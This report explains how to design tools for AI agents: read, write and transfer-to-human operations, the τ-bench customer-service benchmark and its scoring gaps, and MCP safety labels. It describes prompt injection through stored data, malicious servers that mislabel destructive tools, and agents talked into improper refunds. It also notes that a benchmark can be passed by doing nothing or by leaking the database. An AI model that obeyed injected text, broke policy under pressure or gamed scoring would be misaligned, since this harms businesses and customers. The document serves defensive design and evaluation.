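# Tool design for AI agents: read, write and transfer-to-human operations

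## What a tool call is and what kinds of operation an agent can be given

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps that carry out a task, such as cancelling a customer's order or finding a fault in software. The model by itself only produces text, so the agent needs tools to look up the order or cancel it. Tools are functions that the surrounding program offers to the model, each with a name and arguments (the values that the function works on). Tool design means choosing those functions and setting their limits. For example, a shop that runs a customer-service agent must decide which records the agent may read, which it may change, and when it must hand a case to a member of staff.

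A read, or query, returns data without changing any record. A write changes stored data. A transfer to a human, or handoff, is a tool call that ends the agent's part in the case. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes human intervention as a critical safeguard. How much protection it provides depends largely on what the agent can do before the handoff.

### The loop

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel an order. The exchange between program and model then runs as follows, in the order that OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, lays out:

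1. The program sends the model the customer's message, together with a description of every available tool.
2. The model returns the name of a tool and its arguments, here a lookup tool and the order number.
3. The program reads the name and arguments, checks them, and runs the matching function on the shop's database.
4. The program sends the output back to the model with an identifier that ties it to the call.
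5. The model returns another call, this time to the cancellation tool, or writes its reply to the customer. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until a response contains no call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which covers the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* likewise makes the developer's application responsible for execution. Ordinary code therefore handles the model's request before it can affect the shop's records, and the developer can add a check there. Tools that the model's maker runs on its own servers, such as web search, are an exception. Anthropic notes that their execution is usually complete by the time the developer's program sees the call.

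The model receives only a tool's description and its results, not the code behind it. Those results include errors, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends error messages that state what went wrong and what to try next. For example, if an order has already left the warehouse, "order shipped, offer a return" gives the model a next step, which "failed" alone would not.

### The schema

The description in step 1 is the tool's schema, a short machine-readable text. The example below describes a tool that cancels an order. Its name and rules follow a tool that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses to test customer-service agents.

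```json
{
  "name": "cancel_pending_order",
  "description": "Cancel a pending order and refund the customer. Use only after the customer has confirmed the order number and the reason. Do not use for delivered orders.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, such as #W0000000"
      },
      "reason": {
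        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["no longer needed", "ordered by mistake"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The name identifies the function, and the description tells the model what the function does and when to use it. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in how well tools work. It recommends at least three or four sentences, including when the model should not use the tool. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets.

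The remaining fields set the form of the arguments. Each parameter has a type. Both parameters here are text ("string"), but others could be a whole number or a true/false value. The "enum" line lists the permitted values, so the reason for a cancellation must be one of two. "Required" lists the parameters that every call must include, and the line after it forbids extra ones.

The last line switches on strict mode, in which the model's maker enforces the schema as the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces (tokens), and at each step strict mode rules out any token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool whose passenger field takes a whole number. Strict mode ensures that the program receives the number 2, not the word "two" or the digit as text, which the model might otherwise supply. It also ensures that the model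 names a tool that exists.

A well-formed call can still be wrong. If the model mixes up two order numbers in a long conversation, the wrong one still passes the type check because it is also a string. "Ordered by mistake" passes whether or not the customer made a mistake. A type check can't determine whether the shop owes the customer a refund, because that depends on payments, dates and the shop's rules. Code with access to the records, or a person, has to determine that.

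Good schema design limits the errors a model can make. OpenAI advises developers to "make invalid states unrepresentable". For example, giving a light-switch tool one argument instead of separate "on" and "off" arguments prevents a call that sets both. Removing an argument altogether is better still. If the program already has a record of which order the customer selected, the refund tool can be `submit_refund()`, with no arguments, and code can supply the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because a mistaken or manipulated model can't then direct the refund to somebody else's order.

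### Five kinds of operation

A write can insert, update or delete a record. These three operations, together with the query and the transfer to a human, make five kinds. They differ in how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Operation | Example in a shop | What a mistake costs | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Look up an order | A wrong answer, or one customer's address shown to another | There is no record to restore, but nobody can take back disclosed data |
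| Insert | Create a replacement order | A duplicate order, and perhaps a second parcel | Staff can void the record; a parcel already on its way is harder to recover |
| Update | Change a delivery address | Goods go to the wrong place | Yes, if the system kept the old address and somebody notices before dispatch |
| Delete | Remove a customer's account | The shop loses the account and its history | Only from a backup, or if the software merely hid the record |
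| Transfer to a human | Pass a disputed refund to staff | Staff time, and a wait for the customer | Staff can close the case quickly, but the waiting time is gone |

OpenAI divides tools differently, into data tools, action tools and other agents that serve as tools. It counts handing a customer's ticket to a human as an action, like sending an email or updating a record. One reason to treat transfers separately is that the worse error is often failing to make one, while the usual danger with a delete is that the agent calls it when it shouldn't.

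The kind of operation is only a first guide to risk. Cancelling an order changes one database field, which staff could change back in seconds, but the same call also sends money. For that reason, OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it has read-only or write access, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and its financial impact. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, has labels for read-only, additive and destructive tools.

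Read operations are riskier than they sound. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that an attacker might trick a lookup agent into sending out raw customer records when the task called for a summary. A model may also share more than the user intended without any attacker involved. Reads also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text in data the agent will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a delivery note on an order could contain a line asking for a refund, and the lookup tool would pass it to the model with the rest of the order. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), one such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing, and filters that try to separate malicious text from ordinary text do not usually catch attacks of this quality.

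### Narrow tools and general ones

`cancel_pending_order` performs one operation, whereas a tool such as `run_sql` could accept any statement in SQL, the standard language for database commands. The schema for `run_sql` has a single string argument. Strict mode therefore accepts both a statement that looks up one order and a statement that deletes every order, because both are strings.

Suppose the narrow tool is the agent's only write tool, and its code rejects any order that is not pending. The agent then cannot cancel a delivered order, change a price, delete the customer table or modify a thousand records in one call, no matter how badly the model reasons or what text an attacker puts in a delivery note. It can still cancel the wrong pending order, and can keep doing so unless something limits the number of calls.

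*Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's security advice for Android app developers, recommends a tool that reads one type of setting over one that executes any command. This advice applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. For an agent, this covers both the tools it is given and the accounts those tools use.

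A shop that uses narrow tools needs many of them, and models choose less accurately from a long list. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and Google suggests an active set of at most 10 to 20. Overlap also matters, since in OpenAI's experience some developers manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. Anthropic recommends merging related operations into one tool with an "action" argument, so that creating, reviewing and merging a code change become three values of one parameter.

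That advice conflicts somewhat with least privilege, because the developer can no longer set limits by tool name. If the review action is harmless and the merge action needs a person's approval, the program has to check the action argument to tell them apart. A combined tool that accepts only a fixed list of actions still can't be used to run arbitrary SQL. Loading tools only when the task needs them, which OpenAI supports through a search function, keeps the tool list short without combining any tools.

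Some tasks need a general tool, because nobody can write a separate function in advance for every question a business analyst might ask. OpenAI's *Build a data agent* lets the model write its own SQL. The application keeps the database password away from the agent, runs each query through a read-only account, blocks write statements, stops slow queries and returns at most 100 rows. The guide treats the read-only account as the security boundary. Such an agent cannot delete an order, but it can read everything the account can read, which may be far more than the question requires.

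### Where a limit can sit

A developer can place the same rule at several points between the model and the data. For example, a shop may cap refunds at the amount the customer paid and want staff to decide on any refund above $200.

- In the model's instructions, the shop writes the rule as text. This is cheap and covers situations that no programmer foresaw, but it holds only as far as the model follows it.
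- In the schema, the developer leaves out the amount, so the model has no field in which to name a sum.
- In the tool's code, the function looks up the payment, works out what the shop owes and returns an error if the result exceeds $200.
- In the credential, meaning the account or key with which the tool logs in, the shop grants the right to add refunds and withholds the right to delete orders. Android Developers would have the agent act with the permissions of the user it serves, so that it can do nothing that user could not.
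- In the database, a rule rejects any refund larger than the payment, whichever program sends it. This also covers a second refund tool whose author forgot the check.
- With a person, the program holds the refund until a member of staff has decided.

A permission boundary is a limit that holds whatever the model decides. Written instructions don't provide one, and published advice differs on how far to rely on them. OpenAI calls stronger prompts, with documented policies and clear examples, the best mitigation for an agent that offers a refund it should not or deletes information through a misunderstanding. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, tells developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the request rather than rely on the model to judge what it may do. These recommendations are compatible if they address different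 quantities, since better instructions make wrong refunds rarer but don't limit how large one can be.

OpenAI takes a similar position, comparing the agent to a human clerk who can give refunds. The employer gives the clerk rules but expects some customers to mislead or threaten the clerk, so a separate system limits how much any one customer can receive. OpenAI recommends building the same controls for an agent that a human in its job would have.

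A person can either approve or reject one proposed action, after which the agent carries on, or take over the whole case, which is called a transfer. Google advises confirming a call with the user before executing it if the consequences are significant, as when placing an order. OpenAI recommends requiring approval for every operation, including reads, when an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol.

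OpenAI names two main triggers for bringing in a person: the agent has exceeded a set number of failed attempts, or its next action is sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as cancelling an order or authorizing a large refund. Code can detect both by counting failed attempts and checking the tool's name and the amount, then stop the agent and pass the case to a person. Without such code, the transfer is a tool that the model may or may not call, and calling it does not undo any changes the agent has already made.

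## τ-bench: a customer-service tool set with reads, writes and a transfer to a human

τ-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, in which a language model works as a customer-service agent. Yao and colleagues published it in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. The retail part imitates an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the airline part imitates a carrier with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Because the customers and the money are invented, researchers can give an agent write access to these databases and see what it does with it.

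A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky full-size keyboard with a backlight, he will accept one without a backlight. The agent starts with only the company's policy, the tool schemas and the customer's first message, so it has to ask questions, look up records and decide what to change.

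| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 6: find a customer by email, or by name and postcode; look up a customer, an order or a product; list the product types | 5: look up a customer or a reservation; list the airports; search for direct flights or for flights with one stop |
| Writes | 7: cancel a pending order; change its address, items or payment method; change a customer's own address; return or exchange delivered items | 6: book a trip; cancel one; change its flights, passengers or bags; issue a travel certificate |
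| No database access | 2: `calculate` and `transfer_to_human_agents` | The same 2 |

These tools are all narrow, and none of the 13 write tools deletes a record. A cancelled reservation stays in the database with a new status. The transfer tool takes a single argument, a written summary of the customer's problem. It returns "Transfer successful" and ends the conversation, but no human receives the case. τ-bench can therefore show when an agent transfers a case, but not whether a human would have resolved it.

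### An exchange, step by step

The keyboard task ends with a call to `exchange_delivered_order_items`. The schema requires four arguments: the order number, a list of items to send back, a list of new items in the same sequence, and the payment method that covers or receives any difference in price. The function's code then checks that:

1. the order exists and has the status "delivered";
2. the order contains every item that the customer is sending back;
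3. the two lists are the same length;
4. each new item is a version of the same product as the old one, and is available;
5. the payment method belongs to the customer who placed the order and, if it is a gift card, holds enough to cover the difference.

If a check fails, the function returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. If all the checks pass, it calculates the price difference itself, saves the details and changes the order's status to "exchange requested".

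That change of status also enforces the shop's limit of one return or exchange per delivered order. A second call would fail the first check because the order no longer counts as delivered. If an agent exchanges the keyboard before asking about the thermostat, it cannot add the thermostat later, and it has no tool to reverse the exchange. The policy therefore requires the agent to collect all the items before it makes the call.

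The code does not enforce two further rules. According to the tool's description, the agent must explain the exchange to the customer and get an explicit yes before going ahead. The function cannot check this, so a call succeeds even if the customer never agreed to it. The policy also requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. The function does not check the customer's identity either, so if the agent skips that step, a stranger with an order number can have somebody else's order exchanged.

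A real shop could enforce both rules outside the model. Its website could log the customer in and pass the account number directly to the tool. It could also display the proposed exchange with a button and run the function only after the customer presses it. This approval would come from the customer rather than staff, so it would catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong keyboard, but would not stop a customer from approving something the policy forbids.

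### Rules in code and rules in text

The airline policy leaves more to the model. A traveller may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class tickets can still be cancelled, but economy tickets require travel insurance and a reason that the insurance covers, such as illness or bad weather. The `cancel_reservation` tool takes only a reservation number. Its code checks only that the reservation exists, then refunds every payment and marks the trip as cancelled. The policy states that the model must check the rules itself: "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API here is the set of functions the model can call as tools). The same warning follows the rules on changing flights, which forbid changing flights on a basic economy ticket or changing the origin or destination of any trip.

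The tool that issues travel certificates is even less strict, because its code accepts any amount the model supplies. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, and allows it only for certain customers who complain and ask for it.

Code could enforce many of these rules. The airline's database already holds the fare class, booking time, insurance and flight status, so the cancellation tool could look them up and reject a call that breaks the rules. Some researchers now compile policy text into checks of this kind. Other rules depend on facts that no database records, such as whether a traveller is really ill or whether a customer asked for compensation before the agent offered it. For these, the airline has to trust the model's reading of the conversation or have a person look at the case.

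Yao and colleagues tested how much the written rules contribute by deleting the policy from the model's instructions and leaving the tools as they were. They ran the test on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| GPT-4o, 2024 results | With the policy text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks passed | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| Retail tasks passed | 61.2% | 56.8% |

The agent lost two-thirds of its airline score but only about 7% of its retail score. One likely reason is that a model can guess how a shop treats returns but not that a gold member in economy gets three free bags. Retail tools also enforce more of the rules in code, and their descriptions repeat parts of the policy and stayed in place during the test. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows that GPT-4o's compliance in the airline tasks depended heavily on policy text that the tools did not enforce.

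### Act, refuse or transfer

The agent can carry out a request, refuse it or transfer the customer to a human. Under the policy, it must refuse requests that break the rules and transfer the customer "if and only if" the request falls outside what the agent can do. The airline rules give examples of each outcome, and the last column of the table below shows what would happen if the agent made the tool call anyway.

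| The customer wants to | Right outcome under the policy | What the tool's code does if called |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one passenger with another | Act, once the customer has confirmed | Makes the change, confirmed or not |
| Add a passenger to an existing reservation | Refuse | Returns an error, because the number of passengers differs |
| Cancel an uninsured economy ticket three days after booking, because plans changed | Refuse | Cancels the trip and refunds it |
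| Cancel a trip after flying the first leg | Transfer | Cancels the trip and refunds it, including the leg already flown |

The choice between refusing and transferring a request depends on whether staff can do something that the agent can't. Under the policy, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers, so a transfer would only make the customer wait for the same answer. Staff can deal with a partly flown trip, but the agent is not allowed to, so a refusal would leave the customer without help that the airline offers.

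The partly flown trip also shows that a transfer tool offers little protection by itself. The agent has a tool that would cancel the trip and refund it in full. A human gets involved only if the model checks the flight dates, remembers the rule and chooses to transfer the customer instead of cancelling. If the cancellation tool instead returned an error stating that part of the trip has been flown and that staff must handle it, the model could not issue the refund. It could still fail to transfer the customer, who would then get no help.

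The model also receives two different rules about when to transfer. The tool's description, in the code that Yao and colleagues released, permits a transfer if the customer explicitly asks for a human or if the agent cannot resolve the problem with its tools. The policy text permits a transfer only in the second case. The rules therefore conflict when a customer with a simple exchange types "let me talk to a person", because the policy forbids a transfer that the description allows. Neither text instructs the agent to weigh the harm from a mistake against the use of a person's time, which is another way to decide when to escalate.

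Scoring favours the policy's version in any task that requires a change to the database, because a transfer made before the change ends the conversation and the agent fails. A company might reasonably prefer to transfer any customer who asks for a person. Whichever rule it chooses, it should put the same one in the policy and the tool description. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which text the model follows.

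After a transfer, the person taking over needs to know what the agent has already done. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a benchmark in which customers change goals mid-conversation, includes a banking example with a transfer tool that has the same name as τ-bench's. A customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then dispute an unauthorized charge. After the customer confirms, the agent calls the tool to unlock the card and then the tool to file the dispute, which returns an error. The agent offers to transfer the customer to a human, the customer adds a question about wire transfer limits, and the agent hands over the case.

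Its summary mentions the failed dispute and the question about wire transfers, but not the call to unlock the card or that the customer had described the charge as unauthorized. Staff who relied on the summary would not learn that a card with a suspected fraudulent charge might be usable again. The bank's program could avoid this by attaching a list of the agent's writes to every transfer. It ran those calls itself, so it can list them without relying on the model.

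### What the score leaves out

τ-bench scores a task by its result. After the conversation, the scorer computes a hash of the database, a short code that comes out the same only if the contents are the same. It then takes a fresh copy of the database, runs the calls in the task's answer key and computes the hash again. If the two match, the agent passes this part. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a total price, and there the scorer searches the agent's messages for that piece of text. The agent must pass both parts, so a task counts as either 1 or 0.

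This scoring is stricter than checking whether an answer looks right. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a recorded conversation that had passed, and it scored 1 again. When they replaced one write with a well-formed but wrong one, the score fell to 0. A wrong answer to the customer also scored 0.

This method misses anything that leaves no trace in the final database, unless the task requires a particular text. For example, if the agent exchanges the right keyboard without asking first, the database ends up the same as if the customer had consented. An agent could also look up a stranger's order and read out the address without losing a point, because reads don't change the database.

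The scorer cannot detect transfers either. It skips them when it runs the answer key, and they would not change the database anyway. For example, if the agent should transfer a customer who has already flown part of a trip, the database ends up the same whether the agent transfers the customer, refuses the request or never replies.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The requests in these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, so an agent succeeds by leaving the database as it was. An agent built on GPT-4o did worse than the do-nothing agent on the airline tasks, passing 35%. An agent that transferred every customer after the first message would match the do-nothing agent,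 because it would also leave the database unchanged.

The problem is small in retail. Zhang and colleagues ran an empty conversation through the official scorer, and it passed 5 of the 115 tasks, or about 4%. Their figure is a little lower than the 6%, possibly because they counted only tasks whose answer key contains neither a write nor a required text.

Without the policy, GPT-4o scored 10.8% on the airline tasks, far below the 38% that an agent would score by doing nothing. It must have failed many tasks in which it only had to leave the records alone, presumably because it granted requests that the policy would have told it to refuse. The tools did not prevent this. On these tasks, an agent that does nothing can get the same credit as one that follows the policy carefully, but an agent that grants requests it should refuse loses credit.

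The text search has a related weakness. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, and the scorer accepts any message that contains it. An agent could therefore pass by sending the customer the entire database, which would be a serious data breach in a real shop.

Zhu and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, publishing a trivial agent's score next to the others, so that readers can see how much of a result requires any skill. To test handoffs, a benchmark would also have to check whether the agent made the transfer and what the summary contained. Otherwise, an agent could pass by either refusing or transferring, without showing that it can choose correctly between them.

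### What the conversation logs show

Researchers can recover some of what the score leaves out by reading the conversations. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models on the airline tasks, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the agent or the task was at fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

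Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In the other nine flawed tasks, the answer key broke the airline's policy. Five involved forbidden cancellations, three involved certificates for customers who had not made the required change or cancellation, and one involved a forbidden change of destination.

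All nine concern rules that the model is supposed to apply and the tools do not check. If the cancellation tool had rejected forbidden cancellations, the answer keys would have produced errors when the benchmark's designers ran them, and somebody would probably have noticed. People can also easily break rules by accident when those rules exist only as text.

The effect on scores was large. Kirgis and colleagues used a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced to capture consistency. It estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, its score for that task is

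C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark then averages this over all the tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has an ordinary success rate of 75%. For two attempts in a row, its score is C(6, 2) / C(8, 2), which is 15/28 or about 54%. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts gets 0 when *k* is 5. The measure is harsh, but a company with thousands of similar customers needs its agent to apply the refund rules every time. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in eight attempts out of eight on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

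The 13 models averaged 20.8% for five attempts on all 50 airline tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. That is about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25, so the flawed tasks had added almost nothing except failures. The policy-removal test also used the original airline tasks. Its drop from 33.2% to 10.8% is too large to dismiss, but the exact size depends partly on tasks with wrong answers.

Deciding which tasks are flawed is partly a matter of judgment. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two language-model judges flagged nearly all of the 25 flawed tasks, but one also flagged 12 sound tasks and the other flagged 9.

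Kirgis and colleagues then looked for agents that gave in to pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language-model judge searched these conversations for cases where the customer kept pushing and the agent then granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Correct refusals, correct transfers and mistakes unrelated to the pressure did not count against the agent.

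Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had about the same pass^5 score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only thirteen tasks and a judge of this kind makes mistakes. However, even a large difference would not show up in the score, because an agent gets 0 both for wrongly refusing a valid change and for giving an undeserved refund. A wrong refusal annoys the customer, while an undeserved refund costs the airline money and can be repeated by anyone who learns what to say.

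A transfer tool offers little protection against this kind of failure, because an agent that has accepted the customer's argument treats the request as one it can handle itself. A check of the fare and insurance in the cancellation tool would still work, however persuasive the customer was. A cap on the value of certificates would limit the damage even where the facts are in dispute.

### Later scores, and what the surrounding program contributes

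Zhang and colleagues published retail scores for three models in 2026, but on only 15 tasks. With the standard tool-calling setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o each passed 10. Sonnet passed 13 in a second run under identical conditions, so a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence that one model is better than another. These results do not establish that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is nearly as good as the newer Claude models.

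The experiment varied the program around the model. τ-bench comes with four versions of this program, and GPT-4o completed between 6 and 10 tasks when only the version changed. All three models did worst with the version in which the model writes its reasoning and its tool call as ordinary text. With so few tasks, the differences for individual models were not statistically significant.

Some differences between the versions are choices that any agent developer has to make. In the tool-calling version, if the model requests several tools at once, the program runs the first and silently drops the rest, so an agent that requested two cancellations together would get only one. That version also ends the conversation if a call is badly formed, while the version with written reasoning lets the model recover from the same error. A low score may reflect these choices as much as the model's understanding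 of the refund policy.

### Tools in the customer's hands

In the original benchmark, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-bench* (2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools. If a customer's phone has no mobile data, the cause may be a setting on the phone, which the agent can't change. The simulated customer can switch off airplane mode, reseat the SIM card or restart the phone, and report what the screen shows. The agent can look up the account and change the company's records, but it has to tell the customer what to do on the phone and wait for them to do it. Sierra describes the new skill as coordinating with a user and guiding them towards a shared objective. Agents did markedly worse when they shared the tools with a customer than when they controlled all of them.

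The telecom policy covers technical support, overdue bills, suspended lines and choice of plan. It keeps the rule that the agent transfers a customer if and only if the request is outside the scope of its actions, and adds that the agent should first try its best to resolve the problem. This addition discourages the agent from handing over every difficult case, which would look safe but leave staff with all the work. To transfer a customer, the agent calls the transfer tool and then sends a set message asking the customer to hold.

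Giving tools to the customer also weakens the protection of a narrow tool set. A company can choose not to give its agent a tool for erasing phones, but the agent can still advise the customer to do a factory reset. If the customer does, the reset erases their photos without any call that the company's code could have rejected. Because the agent should try everything it can before a transfer, the customer may already have followed several such instructions by the time a person sees the case.

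## The Model Context Protocol: labels for read-only, additive and destructive tools

τ-bench defines all of its own tools, so it is clear what each one can change. A company that connects its agent to somebody else's tools often doesn't have that information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how AI applications connect to such tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server offers a list of tools, and a client inside the AI application fetches that list for the model and sends the model's calls to the server.

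Servers have been able to label their tools since the protocol's March 2025 revision, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Four true-or-false labels describe how a tool behaves and help the client decide how to handle a call, for example whether to ask the user first.

### The four labels

| Label | Question | Default if the label is missing | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
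| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can the tool do more than add things? | True | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating a call with the same arguments have no further effect? | False | If true, retry a failed call |
| `openWorldHint` | Can the tool interact with outside entities, as a web search does? | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

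The questions and defaults follow the Model Context Protocol schema, where the second and third labels apply only to tools that write. The client behaviour comes from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog.

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool is a destructive write. Suppose the shop's `delete_account` tool has no labels. A client that mistook it for a lookup could run it without asking the user, and the shop would lose the account. Mistaking an unlabelled lookup for a delete only makes the user click once more than necessary. This default also covers servers from before March 2025, which could not have had labels.

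The labels are optional, which makes it easier to publish a server. Hungerford and colleagues report that, as a result, many servers have none and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A strict client would ask the user about every call to an unlabelled server. People who face constant prompts may stop reading them, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code.

The label for repeated calls matters when a connection fails. Suppose the client asks the server to create a replacement order, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The client can't tell whether the order exists. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), under the July 2026 revision the client can no longer resume a broken reply and must send the call again as a new request. If the first request went through, the second could send the customer another parcel, so the client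 should look up the order before resending the request. The server's developer can also prevent duplicates by giving each replacement order a unique number and having the tool ignore requests with a number it has already processed.

### The labels applied to five kinds of operation

The five kinds of shop operation do not appear in the protocol's definitions, so the table below is this report's own analysis. It assumes that every tool works only with the shop's own systems.

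| Operation | Read-only? | Destructive? | Idempotent? | Open world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: look up an order | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |
| Insert: create a replacement order | No | No | Usually no | No |
| Update: set a delivery address | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete: remove a customer's account | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfer: pass a disputed refund to staff | No | No | Usually no | No |

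An insert leaves existing records alone, but repeating the call usually adds a second record. An update overwrites the old value. Setting the same address twice has no further effect, but an update that adds $10 to a customer's credit adds another $10 each time it runs. Deleting an account twice has the same result as deleting it once, even if the second call returns an error.

The update and the delete get the same labels, even though staff can correct an address but may be unable to restore a deleted account. Sam Morrow, who leads the development of GitHub's MCP server, named reversibility as a gap in an interview with Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents. The labels also leave out money, which OpenAI includes in its risk rating.

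The last column also needs care, because the shop's order database is a closed system but a delivery note stored in it may carry a prompt injection. A client that checked only the output of open-world tools would miss the injection.

The transfer has the same labels as the insert, because passing a case to staff adds a ticket to their queue. No label marks the tool as one that passes the case to a person. A client that removed every write tool to make an agent safer would also remove the agent's only way to reach a human. If the client kept the transfer tool, it would have no standard signal to stop the agent after the transfer, and the agent could keep changing an order that a member of staff is working on.

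A developer could keep the transfer tool available by labelling it read-only. That label would be accurate for τ-bench's version, which changes no record, but false in a shop where a transfer opens a ticket. The protocol also lets developers attach their own fields to a tool. A shop that runs both the client and the server would do better to add a field that marks transfers and program its client to stop the agent after a transfer. Other companies' clients would not recognize the field.

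The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The Model Context Protocol (2025) overview requires the user's explicit consent before any call, so skipping confirmation for a read-only tool complies with the overview only if the user has agreed in advance.

### Labels that a client cannot trust

Each server labels its own tools, so a malicious server could label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files when the model calls it. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use such a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer replied that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display name.

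As a compromise, the maintainers called all the labels hints. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust.

Much of Spahr-Summers's objection still applies despite this compromise. A client that follows the defaults already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, so a label can change its behaviour only by making it less careful, for example by letting it skip a confirmation. An attacker would fake those labels. A client can safely believe anyone's warning that a tool is destructive, but it should have assumed that anyway.

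The labels are therefore most useful where trust already exists, such as when a company runs its own servers behind a login. Clients could treat these servers differently from those a user finds on the internet. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most clients don't, and treat the user's decision to install a server as enough evidence of trust.

### Hints, contracts and GitHub's read-only mode

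Hungerford and colleagues distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. They argue that if a proposed label is useful only when it is true, its author wants a contract, which belongs in the authorization system, the network connection or the program that runs the tools. For example, a tool could send data out despite a label declaring that it never does, but a firewall that blocks outgoing connections would stop the data.

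Code can still use a label to decide what to enforce. GitHub's MCP server does this in its read-only mode, as Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes. The server offers only tools whose `readOnlyHint` is true, so it treats a tool with no label as a write tool. The tester then called `create_repository`, a write tool missing from the list, as a client that ignored the list might do, and the server returned an unknown-tool error.

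This works because GitHub writes both the labels and the code that acts on them. But if a GitHub developer marked a write tool as read-only by mistake, the filter would let it through. The tester therefore recommends combining the mode with a limited access token, the key the server uses to log in to GitHub.

The token separately limits what the model can do. With an older type of token, the server hides tools that the token's permissions don't cover (GitHub, 2026). With the newer fine-grained type, the server shows every tool, but GitHub's systems reject any call the token doesn't permit. Read-only mode and the token both apply regardless of what the model decides, but only the token still protects against writes when a tool is wrongly labelled as read-only.

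About 17% of users had enabled read-only mode as of March 2026. The other 83% didn't necessarily need to write. Morrow (2026), in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, recalled that users generally kept the default settings, although changing them took only a small edit to a configuration file. The read-only label is standard, so any client could have offered the same filter for every server, but in March 2026 none did.

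More commonly, clients use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. VS Code and Copilot CLI, two programs for writing software, ask before write and destructive operations. However, clients did not show the labels in the prompt to help the user decide. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit the damage an agent can do, while large companies want more labels than the protocol has.

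### Why risk depends on the combination of tools

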